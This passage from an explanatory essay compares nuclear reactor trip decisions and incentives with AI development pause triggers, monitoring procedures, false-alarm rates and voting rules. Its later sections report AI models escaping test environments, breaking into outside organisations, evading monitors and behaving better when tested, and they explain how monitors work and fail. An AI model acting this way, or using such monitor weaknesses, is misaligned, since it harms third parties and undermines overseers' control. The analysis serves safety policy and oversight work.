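| From operator error | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Share of the time spent running | 75% | 67% | 67% |

Outages from operator error fell by about three-quarters, and those from equipment failure by about three-fifths. This is consistent with the training having worked, although the drop in equipment failures accounts for most of the total reduction.

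Rates like these can mislead, because the risk of an outage changes during a spell. It is high in the first days after a restart, then stays fairly steady, then rises again if the spell is long. David and colleagues therefore used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates the risk of an unplanned outage at each moment of a spell, given that the reactor has run until then. The model gives each plant a separate level of risk in each period. It also adjusts for the time since refuelling, the length of the previous outage and whether the plant was in its first year.

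The simple rates fell about as much between the first two periods as between the last two, but in the model the fall came mostly after 1985 and was concentrated in plants that had started with a high risk. Most plants with a low or moderate risk showed no significant improvement.

The late timing fits reforms that took years to have an effect. But every American plant went through the reforms, so the study has no comparison group, and some of the improvement could have come from experience alone.

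Its measure is harder to manipulate than a scram count because it includes slow manual shutdowns. A crew could not improve the figure by shutting down gradually instead of scramming, but could still improve it by not shutting down at all.

### State schemes that rewarded output

Until the late 1990s, state commissions set the prices that most American utilities charged. A utility could often pass the cost of replacement power on to its customers, so an outage cost its owners much less than the lost output was worth. Some commissions tried to correct this by setting a target for a plant's capacity factor, its actual output as a share of the maximum. The utility earned a reward for beating the target or paid a penalty for missing it. An early NRC paper counted eleven states with incentive plans for operating nuclear plants.

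After Three Mile Island, the NRC planned to study whether financial strain might tempt a utility to cut corners, according to the NRC's *Task IV.F*. Incentive schemes raised a similar question about financially healthy companies. The NRC responded with a policy statement, *Possible Safety Impacts of Economic Performance Incentives* (1991). The agency's main concern was that a utility might hurry work, take short cuts or "delay a shutdown for maintenance" to meet a target.

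The NRC objected most to "sharp thresholds", under which a plant that narrowly misses its target has to pay much or all of the cost of replacement power. If missing a yearly target costs the owner $20 million, a plant that is 0.3 percentage points above the target in December would lose the whole amount because of a two-day outage, which lowers the year's capacity factor by 0.55 points. The same outage would not change the penalty for a plant well above or well below the target.

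If the penalty is the owner's only loss from a trip and failing to trip when there is real danger costs $10 billion, tripping the plant in December is worth it only if the chance of danger is above 1 in 500. A sliding scale that charged $20 million for missing the target by 10 points would charge $1.1 million for the same outage, which would lower the threshold to about 1 in 9,000 in both June and December.

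The NRC also objected to measuring performance over short periods. It suggested a rolling average over three or four years, and a "null zone" around the target in which the utility neither gains nor loses. Over three years, a two-day outage moves the average by only 0.18 percentage points, so fewer plants are close enough to the threshold for one shutdown to matter. A longer period also gives maintenance time to pay for itself. A null zone still creates a sharp threshold if there is a large penalty just beyond its edge.

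The NRC received 37 comments on its draft. Most of the state commissions that replied argued that rational schemes do not harm safety, and many reported that they used none of the features the NRC disliked. New York had a sliding scale. North Carolina used long-term averages and did not automatically penalise a utility that could show it had run its plant prudently. Many utilities, which stood to pay the penalties, wanted the NRC to discourage the schemes.

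The utility PG&E defended its own scheme, a 1988 settlement under which it bore the risk of equipment failures and long outages at the Diablo Canyon plant in California for 28 years. Because it would still bear that risk decades later, the company had a reason to keep the plant in good condition.

The NRC believed that the incentive schemes had little influence on safety at the time. It described delayed shutdowns as something a utility might do, but gave no example. According to the NRC's *Policy Statement on Economic Performance Incentive Regulation and Associated Monitoring Activities* (1990), the agency's chairman had doubted that any statement was needed, although he approved the draft for comment.

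The concern was also mainly about decisions that take hours or days, such as whether to shut down to repair a leaking valve. An automatic trip happens too quickly for managers to consider the target, so the schemes could influence trips only indirectly, through the maintenance that prevents them and through manual shutdowns.

### When owners bear the full cost

In the late 1990s and 2000s about half of American reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold power at market prices. These companies could no longer pass the cost of an outage on to customers, so every lost day reduced their profit. Some plants were also struggling to compete. *Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach*, testimony from Congress's audit office, cites a 1998 study in which as many as 26 plant sites had production costs above the expected price of power.

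In a notice on the likely effects of price deregulation, the NRC accepted evidence that efficiently run plants were also the safest, but warned that excessive cost-cutting for short-term gain could harm safety later. The sale of half the fleet made it possible to test this, because the other half stayed under price regulation.

*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) uses a difference-in-differences design, comparing the change at the sold reactors with the change over the same years at the unsold ones. This removes trends that affected the whole industry. The design assumes that the timing of a sale was unrelated to the reactor's safety. Hausman argues that state electricity laws drove the timing, and found no significant difference in safety between the two groups in 1996–98, before the sales began. The sample has 103 reactors. In the table, "power changes" are unplanned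 ones, and the last column adjusts for the sold reactors' higher output.

| Measure | Estimated effect of sale | Estimated effect for the same output |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned trips and power changes | −17% | −28% |
| Fires | −46% | −54% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the NRC | −35% | −42% |

The total radiation dose to workers also fell by about 25 per cent. The individual estimates are imprecise. For trips and power changes, the range for the overall effect runs from a reduction of about a third to an increase of 6 per cent. The estimates that hold output constant are more certain, except for fires. In a summary for LSE (2014), Hausman calls the estimates noisy because unsafe events are infrequent, but reports that the results are similar under several specifications.

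Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis of trips and power changes after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. They found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009 or used only the years before 2008. Hausman replied to their criticisms in *Comment* (2019).

The effect depends on two particular years, so it is weak evidence that the sales improved safety by preventing upsets. But neither analysis found that trips became more frequent, which gives some reassurance that stronger financial incentives did not cause more upsets.

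Trip counts are also an ambiguous measure of whether financial pressure makes operators hesitate to shut down, because they fall both when maintenance improves and when a crew keeps running a reactor it should shut down. The other measures help to tell these apart, since hesitation would not prevent fires or reduce the dose to workers. Hausman also checked how often the NRC had penalised plants for withholding information or for punishing staff who raised safety concerns. Both kinds of violation were less common after a plant was sold, but they are too rare for a firm conclusion.

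### Whether safety and output rise together

NEI takes the long record as proof that "a well-run plant is a safe plant", and an efficient one. It reports that every INPO and NRC performance indicator improved over the 20 years to 2020, and that the risk calculated with the NRC's models fell by a factor of 3 to 7 at a range of representative plants.

The risk models use trip frequency as an input, so calculated risk falls when trips fall, whatever the reason. They are therefore not independent evidence. Output and safety have not always moved together. The 47 reactors that David and colleagues studied had far fewer unplanned outages per year of running in 1986–91 than before Three Mile Island, yet they ran for a smaller share of the time, partly because of long shutdowns that the NRC had pushed for in the late 1980s.

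NEI's correlation between higher output and lower risk has held for the past three decades because good maintenance prevents breakdowns, which does both. This is a reason for utilities to spend money on maintenance, but it doesn't help a crew decide whether to trip the reactor over an unexplained alarm. By then the quality of the maintenance is already fixed, and continuing to run earns more money but carries more risk than tripping.

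Hesitation of this kind would not show up in industry figures even if it were common. If a reactor had 0.45 scrams a year, each shutting it down for two days, and its crew avoided one in ten of them, it would run about two more hours a year, adding about 0.025 per cent to its output. The extra risk would depend on which trips the crew avoided, which a count of trips could not show.

A better test would compare the share of trips that crews start manually at sold and unsold reactors. If owners who bear the full cost of an outage made their crews hesitate, that share would be smaller at the sold reactors. If each group accounts for about half of NukeWorker's 779 scrams, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 percentage points, so a drop from the overall share of 40 per cent to 30 per cent would be detectable. The comparison would have to allow for reactor type, because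 boiling-water reactors have procedures that require manual scrams and are more common among the sold reactors.

### The 2026 cut in inspections

In February 2026 the NRC's staff cited the fall in scrams as one reason to inspect plants less. They reported that scrams had averaged about half as many a year since 2020 as in 2000–2004, and that the yearly number of accident precursors had fallen by about 60 per cent over 25 years. Serious inspection findings had averaged about 70 per cent fewer a year since 2015 than in 2000–2014, partly because the security thresholds had changed.

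The commissioners voted for the new programme on 25 March 2026, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Together with earlier changes and a proposal for security inspections, it reduces routine inspection hours by 38 per cent. Routine inspection at a site with two pressurised-water reactors would fall from about 2,000 hours a year to about 1,250.

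NRC staff acknowledged a slight rise in scrams towards 2024. With about 45 scrams a year, random variation alone would commonly move the count by 7 in either direction, so a slight rise over two years could be chance or the start of a worsening trend.

The fall in precursors only partly supports the fall in scrams, because some trips are themselves precursors. The two figures together can still help show whether crews hesitated to trip. If crews had lowered the scram count by putting off trips that their plants needed, the remaining events should have become more serious on average. Instead, precursors fell slightly more than scrams, so the number of precursors per scram fell by about a fifth. This check is rough, since many precursors are equipment faults that never caused a trip.

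The case for cutting inspections also depends on plants continuing to perform as well with fewer of them. Plants improved while inspectors were spending 2,000 to 2,200 hours a year at a typical site, so inspection may have been one of the causes. The NRC staff credited plant modifications, better maintenance and fewer single-point vulnerabilities, but conceded that they could not calculate exactly how many inspection hours a given level of performance requires. At least one NRC employee formally disagreed with another part of the package, which raises the threshold for documenting minor findings.

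Inspectors will still follow up individual scrams, and at least two will remain stationed at each site, where they are well placed to notice a crew that waited for the automatic system to act. A repair that managers put off until the next refuelling shows up in maintenance records, but the staff's plan ends the separate inspection of maintenance effectiveness and moves selected parts of it into two other procedures.

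## What sets off a pause in AI development and what a false alarm costs

AI developers also have to decide when to halt work, and they can make the same two mistakes as a reactor's protection system. A pause trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that requires a developer or government to halt specified AI work once it is met. A false alarm occurs when a pause trigger fires but the danger it is meant to detect is absent. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both halted some of their work in 2026, though not always under a rule set in advance.

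### Three kinds of trigger

A capability test measures what a model can do when staff ask it to do something dangerous. OpenAI's rulebook, the Preparedness Framework, has a Critical level for skill at cyberattacks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach it. One is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The other is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result. The threshold is less exact than a reactor's pressure setpoint, because somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many".

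A test can also read too high, as a faulty sensor can. OpenAI's model Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks. The company worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, a problem called contamination, so it built a second version of the test from 20 flaws made public more recently.

An incident trigger fires after something has gone wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. After an event like this, managers have to find out how much of their other work has the same weakness. Smaller failures can also lead to a pause. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in new ways while staff were using it. Tests before deployment had not caught these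 failures, and OpenAI paused access.

False alarms are less likely when an incident sets off the pause, but a company could still pause over something its models did not do. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, the research lab Transluce reported attempts to hack a Canadian government website. The attempts resembled the behaviour of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce did not confidently attribute them to the company.

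A monitor checks what a model does while it works and can catch a problem before it causes harm, but the staff on duty have only minutes to decide whether to stop the model.

In all three cases, the developer currently judges its own alarm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

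### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the monitoring procedure the company was using in August 2026. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the model's actions and any written reasoning. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat the safeguards. They examine only what the detectors pass on, so staff never learn of behaviour that the detectors miss.

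OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring system picks up the activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the flag is a false positive, and if they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Up to an hour can therefore pass between detection and the pause.

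The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, so doubt leads to a pause, much as a loss of power trips a de-energise-to-trip system. But a reactor's rods fall by themselves once the current stops, while people have to carry out OpenAI's pause. The company aims for a fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Axios also reports OpenAI's claim that its current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. The claim covers only the incident that prompted the new system, so it is weak evidence about other kinds of attack.

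The procedure soon failed. On 20 September, a research model training in an environment meant to be offline found a gap in the network filtering and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the run went on for about two hours too long.

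The Salem failures of 1983 were similar, but the operators there stepped in by hand within half a minute.

### The pauses of 2026

| Company and date | What set it off | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 7 August | Tests that could not rule out the Critical level | Astra work that missed new security requirements | Some small training runs still on hold on 1 September |
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, but the largest run waited until 28 August |
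| OpenAI, September | A model that reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, 28 September | Researchers' safety concerns | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No end date at the time |
| Anthropic, summer | Break-ins at three organisations | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks |

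OpenAI halted some Astra work before it knew whether the model had reached the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that on 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" Critical capabilities. Further tests confirmed the suspicion. On the 20 newer flaws, Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and used two unknown flaws to do so. In tests led by human experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. On 1 September OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level.

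The alarm was therefore right about what Astra could do, but the evidence is mixed on whether Astra would do it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) interpreted a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to mean that Astra was showing signs of acting against its intended goals. Two weeks later OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far, meaning the one that best does what its developers intend. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after off-limits targets 56 per cent of the time, while Astra never did.

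The August training pause concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a high score. The danger was real, since the models had already broken into another company. OpenAI concluded from the incident that its models can find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems if safeguards are insufficient.

Later evidence suggests that this pause ended too soon. OpenAI had cut many of the links through which models in training might reach the internet, but kept some for logging, metrics and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. The company later had AI agents attack its own systems, and they found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services. Training probably restarted in August with those routes open.

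The September pause also had a real cause, although a model asking a chatbot for help did little harm in itself. The NRC would call a similar event in a reactor a precursor. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and resumed training on 1 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's figure of 11 days, which must count from the escape on 20 September. The agents that tested the defences had escaped their isolated environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI said the agents found no easy route to the internet that also hid their activity from its monitors.

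METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that a review earlier in the year had found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI now trains its most capable models without internet access.

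Much less is public about GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Without the test results, outsiders cannot tell whether the model was dangerous or the researchers were being cautious.

Anthropic's summer suspension followed the same kind of incident as the one involving Hugging Face. On 30 July the company disclosed that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. It halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The break-ins had already happened, so this was not a false alarm.

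The November delay is different because no alarm set it off. Amodei said that the company wanted a higher standard of safety before pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, and that it would extend the delay beyond January if progress was too slow. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Because this wait happens every time, it cannot be a false alarm, and the company can plan around it as a plant plans around a refuelling outage.

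### What the pauses cost

A reactor stops earning money as soon as it trips, so its owner can estimate the cost from the hours offline and the price of power. An AI company that pauses training keeps selling its existing models. The pause costs it money later, if it delays the next model, and outsiders can't calculate that cost from current revenue.

Most of the published losses are delays, and the table gives the main ones. OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It wrote that the new security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. After the September escape, it abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned a new one. It also used a vast amount of computing power on the agents that attacked its own defences, according to Business Standard.

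Monitoring costs money even when no alarm sounds. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models, although the figure varies a lot between workloads. OpenAI also warned that Astra's safety checks would occasionally stop customers' legitimate work, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused task and continue, but a task running through the company's programming interface stops.

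Because of its delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research runs have continued, which recovers some of the lost time.

The delay may also reduce Anthropic's lead. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, he had earlier said that holding back another model, Mythos, from February to June probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead.

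The stock market's reaction can't be used to estimate the cost of the delay. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major index was adding the company.

Not all of these losses were due to false alarms. In September the company had a hole to repair, and it used the 11 days to find others as well. A pause over a false alarm could also lead to useful repairs, which would offset part of the loss.

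### How many alarms would be real

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose 1 review in 200 involves real danger, and the detector catches 80 per cent of those cases but raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of the harmless ones. In 10,000 reviews there are 50 dangerous cases, and the detector catches 40 of them. Of the 9,950 harmless cases, about 498 set off an alarm. That makes 538 alarms, of which 40, or about 7 per cent, are real.

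| Real danger | Detection | False alarm rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 80% | 5% | 7% |
| 1 in 200 | 100% | 5% | 9% |
| 1 in 200 | 80% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 1 in 20 | 80% | 5% | 46% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 80% | 5% | 0.8% |

Detecting every real danger would hardly raise the share of alarms that are genuine, because nearly all alarms come from harmless cases. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5 to 0.4 per cent raises that share to a half. The share is also higher when danger is more common, so an alarm deserves more weight just after an incident than in a quiet month.

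An 80 per cent detection rate may be too high. Anthropic tested the monitoring described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 with 40 simulated attacks, running the monitor ten times on each. According to Axios, the monitor missed 20 of them in all ten runs and caught only 8 in all ten. It must have caught each of the other 12 between one and nine times, so a single check would catch between 23 and 47 per cent of the attacks. With the other figures unchanged, only 2 to 5 per cent of alarms would then be real.

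Real danger may also be much rarer than 1 in 200 when counted per run. If each of Anthropic's three break-ins came from a single run among the 141,000 it reviewed, the rate was 1 in 47,000. A detector that caught 80 per cent of dangerous runs and raised false alarms on 5 per cent of the others would then give about 7,000 false alarms and two or three real ones. Each break-in may have involved several runs, but false alarms would still far outnumber real ones.

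This is why OpenAI's procedure has people check an alarm before they pause anything. If responders in the first example cleared nine out of ten false alarms within 30 minutes and never cleared a real one, they would pause about 90 times, 40 of them for real dangers. Any real alarm they cleared by mistake would add to the 10 dangers the detector missed.

By the expected-cost rule used earlier for reactor trips, pausing on all 538 alarms is worthwhile, even though few are real, if a missed danger is more than about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. The harder problem is keeping responders attentive when 12 alarms in 13 are false. Ye warns that operators at chemical plants stop trusting a system that trips too often, and the same seems likely here.

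### Why a false alarm is hard to recognise

After a reactor trip, engineers can use the recorded pressures and temperatures to calculate whether the reactor was heading toward a limit. For an AI model, the equivalent question is usually what the model would have done next, and there is no established way to calculate that.

If a company pauses AI development and nothing bad happens, either there was no danger or the pause prevented it. A precautionary scram of a boiling-water reactor that has lost its pumps leaves the same uncertainty. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January and the new model behaves well, nobody will know whether the six-week pause was necessary.

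Finding flaws during a pause is weak evidence that the alarm was real, because a thorough search of any large computer system will probably find some. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems around its November delay, although no incident had prompted the delay. If a search finds serious flaws 95 per cent of the time when the alarm is real and 90 per cent when it is false, finding them would raise the chance that the alarm was real only from 7.4 to 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's September alarm is more convincing because the model had used the gap that the monitor reported.

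Good behaviour in a test is ambiguous too. Astra left the off-limits targets alone, but a model that had detected the trap would have done the same. OpenAI says these results describe behaviour under test conditions, not in normal use.

Incidents can also go undisclosed for months. One of OpenAI's agents bypassed restrictions on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June, and the company told the authorities only in September, according to TechSpot. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test, and Google disclosed it in September after a newspaper asked. Anyone who had counted alarms and incidents in July would have underestimated the rate of real danger and might have dismissed a true alarm as false.

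The people best able to judge whether an alarm is false also gain the most from calling it false, because work can then continue. Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for its delayed training run or will see the new one. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees could check the dates and the alarms. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

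## Whether several detectors could vote on an AI pause

Outside evaluators could check a developer's alarms, and a rule could also count their findings alongside the developer's own and require a pause when enough of them agree, as two channels out of four trip a reactor.

### Four evaluations and one vote

Suppose that four evaluations examine each new model. Each one raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of harmless models and misses 20 per cent of dangerous ones, and their errors are independent. Under 2oo4, a false pause takes at least two false alarms, which has a probability of

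1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 5.2 per cent

A dangerous model gets through only if at least three evaluations miss it:

4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴ = 2.7 per cent

Voting therefore halves the false alarms and makes misses about seven times rarer. In the reactor example, the same vote made misses 2,500 times rarer, because each channel failed on 1 demand in 100, compared with 1 in 5 for each detector here.

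The figure of 2.7 per cent assumes that the evaluations miss dangers independently. All of them may miss the same danger because nobody thought to test for it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a system that explained how to build bombs when asked in Morse code, a flaw that testers discovered only after its release. If all four evaluations are blind to 10 per cent of dangerous models, the miss rate is 10 per cent plus 2.7 per cent of the rest, or about 12 per cent. Adding more evaluations with the same blind spot could not bring it below 10 per cent.

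If the 20 per cent miss rate already included the invisible cases, the total would be 10.5 per cent. Half of each evaluation's misses would then be shared, giving a beta factor of 50 per cent, compared with the 5 per cent used earlier for reactors.

The last column of the table assumes that 1 model in 200 is dangerous and that there is no blind spot.

| Rule | False pauses | Missed dangers | Missed dangers with the blind spot | Share of pauses that are real |
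|---|---|---|---|---|
| One evaluation | 10% | 20% | 28% | 4% |
| 1oo4 | 34% | 0.2% | 10% | 1% |
| 2oo4 | 5% | 3% | 12% | 9% |
| 3oo4 | 0.4% | 18% | 26% | 53% |

3oo4 looks attractive for an AI pause, though reactor designers have little reason to consider it. It misses about as many dangers as a single evaluation and causes 1/27 as many false pauses. On these numbers, 2oo4 is the better choice only if a missed danger is more than about 63 times as bad as a false pause, and 1oo4 only if it is more than about 2,300 times as bad.

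### What could serve as a channel

| Possible channel | What it detects | What it shares with the others |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's capability tests | What a model can do when asked | Public test material; the developer's interest in continuing |
| Outside evaluators | The same, plus gaps in the safeguards | Often the same test material; access that the developer grants |
| Incident reports | What models have already done | The developer's logs and monitors |
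| Measures of research speed | How much AI is accelerating AI research | The developer's records and staff surveys |

These channels share some of the same faults. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI research, and list the weaknesses of each. Test tasks from public sources can leak into training data. Tests also saturate, meaning that models score too well for the results to distinguish them, as happened when Claude Opus 4.6 took Anthropic's cyber evaluations. A second measure, which compares AI systems with human researchers, has many of the same problems because it uses the same kind of test. A vote that included both measures would count some faults twice. Some models also recognise tests and behave better in them, which would distort every channel that relies on test behaviour.

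Records of ordinary use avoid some of these problems. When OpenAI's staff tried out the long-task model that led to an earlier pause, it responded to some stuck processes with a command that would have ended every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Ordinary use caught what testing had missed, but these records reveal a problem only after a model has done something wrong, and the developer holds the logs. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, point out that developers see most of the early signs of danger and have the least incentive to report them.

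The developer's interests are therefore the hardest fault to remove. The developer could influence all four channels without falsifying any results, by choosing the test setup, delaying an evaluator's access or defining "incident" narrowly.

Two other channels would not depend on how a model behaves. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a set amount of computing. This amount is easy to measure in advance, but Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call it a very imperfect proxy for risk. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose that independent auditors ask the staff responsible for a piece of research to explain it without AI help. If the staff failed, work on it would stop until they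 had fixed the problem. Contaminated test data could not affect this channel, but it could still cause a needless pause if staff misunderstood a harmless project.

Very different channels may not all respond to the same danger. Four pressure sensors should all respond to high pressure, but a model that is good at designing pathogens might not speed up AI research or cause any incident. If only two of the four channels could detect a danger, both would have to catch it, and 2oo4 would miss it 36 per cent of the time. If only one could, 2oo4 would always miss it.

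Reactors address this with local coincidence, in which each quantity has its own four sensors. A developer could run four evaluations for each kind of danger and vote on each kind separately. With four kinds of danger, the chance that a harmless model causes a false pause rises to 19 per cent under 2oo4, or 1.5 per cent under 3oo4. The scheme would take 16 evaluations, and few dangers have four independent tests.

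Some evidence should not need a second vote. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) argues that one verified, severe failure can justify action even without an estimate of how common such failures are. Gomez and colleagues' scheme similarly escalates some incidents immediately, including the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a developer losing control of a model. Voting is more useful for ambiguous signals, such as a high test score.

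### Bypass and missing results

Staff would have to take an evaluation out of service if its questions had leaked into training or if models had saturated it. Bypassing it leaves a 2oo3 vote, which misses 10 per cent of dangerous models and falsely pauses 3 per cent of harmless ones. Counting it as a vote to pause leaves a 1oo3 vote, which misses 0.8 per cent and falsely pauses 27 per cent. If 1 model in 200 is dangerous, counting it as a vote to pause is better than bypassing it only if missing a dangerous model is more than about 500 times as bad as pausing a harmless one.

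The same choice arises when a result is late, but incentives also matter. If late results drop out of the vote, a developer that expects bad news gains by delaying access. If they count as votes to pause, an evaluator can help stop the work by doing nothing. A fair rule would count a result as a vote to pause if it was late because the developer withheld access. Other late results would get a fixed period in bypass, like the 48 hours that the NRC once allowed for a failed channel at Babcock & Wilcox plants. A second missing result should count as a vote to pause whoever caused the delay. If both missing results were bypassed, the two remaining evaluations would have to agree, and they would miss 36 per cent of dangers.

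Even a result that arrives on time can be inconclusive. OpenAI's August halt to some of its Astra work treated "cannot tell" as a vote to pause. But *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that safety testers told the company they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. The article argues for a slowdown and describes this in one sentence, so the testers' full findings may have been more qualified. The two cases also differ, since one concerned what Astra could do and the other how it would behave. A voting rule would have to specify in advance how to count an inconclusive result of each kind.

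The nearest equivalent to de-energise-to-trip would be a permission to train that expires unless enough evaluations renew it. OpenAI's 30-minute rule already works this way for a single alert. Amodei's legislative proposals are partly similar. According to UA.News, they would require a risk assessment before each new training run and before a company uses a model internally. A missing assessment would hold up the run, though an inconclusive one might not.

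### Testing the detectors

Evaluators can test a detector by deliberately creating the danger it is meant to find. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest instructing a model to sabotage experiments or insert hidden weaknesses, then counting how often the developer's oversight catches it. They warn that such tests must run in a closed environment, which makes them less realistic.

Testing on small samples would leave the vote's miss rate very uncertain. If a detector misses 8 of 40 planted dangers, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 35 per cent. Four such detectors voting 2oo4 could then miss from 0.4 to 13 per cent of dangers, even if their errors were independent. Planted tests also cannot reveal a blind spot that the detectors share with the people who planted the dangers.

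Detectors also need maintenance. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that indicators become occasional check-ins without steady funding, and proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers and governments would file plans stating what would trigger action and what they would then do. Exercises would test the plans, including the link between the vote and the pause, which failed at Salem and again in OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September. A company that failed to act on its own trigger could forfeit a bond.

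### Published proposals

Few published proposals combine indicators, and none of those sets a voting rule. The closest is the set of 14 measures that Chan, Padarath and colleagues call "most useful in combination". In their example, AI plays a larger part in important decisions while the defects in its work also increase, which together could raise significant concerns. This resembles a 2oo2 vote, but they do not state how large either increase would have to be.

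In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, want companies to report such indicators to governments and auditors. They cite the NRC as a model for placing outside supervisors inside AI companies, and suggest preparing ways to pause particular research workloads. They give no trigger values either. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI publish measures of automated research but have not proposed values that would trigger limits.

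Amodei's plan would use several evaluators side by side. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists testing and auditing as one principle and evaluators embedded in the company as another. UA.News reports that government agencies or licensed independent organisations would review models and that a regulator could ban the release of a dangerous one. The evaluators would act as several sensors, but the regulator would make the final decision by weighing their findings with its own judgement.

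Gomez and colleagues use a sequence of eight criteria to decide whether an AI incident needs international attention. They tried it on ten cases, escalating five, issuing a lower-level alert for two and discarding three. They discarded one of the three, an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. In a sequence like this, a case wrongly discarded at an early step is never checked against the later criteria.

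They also found that the scheme shares a weakness with local coincidence: both can miss a problem that shows up in several measures but doesn't reach the threshold in any one. Two cases scored 3 out of 5 for severity in several categories of harm but never reached the required 4, although regulators had clearly treated them as severe. The scheme caught these cases only by grouping related incidents and assessing them together.

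### Where the reactor comparison fails

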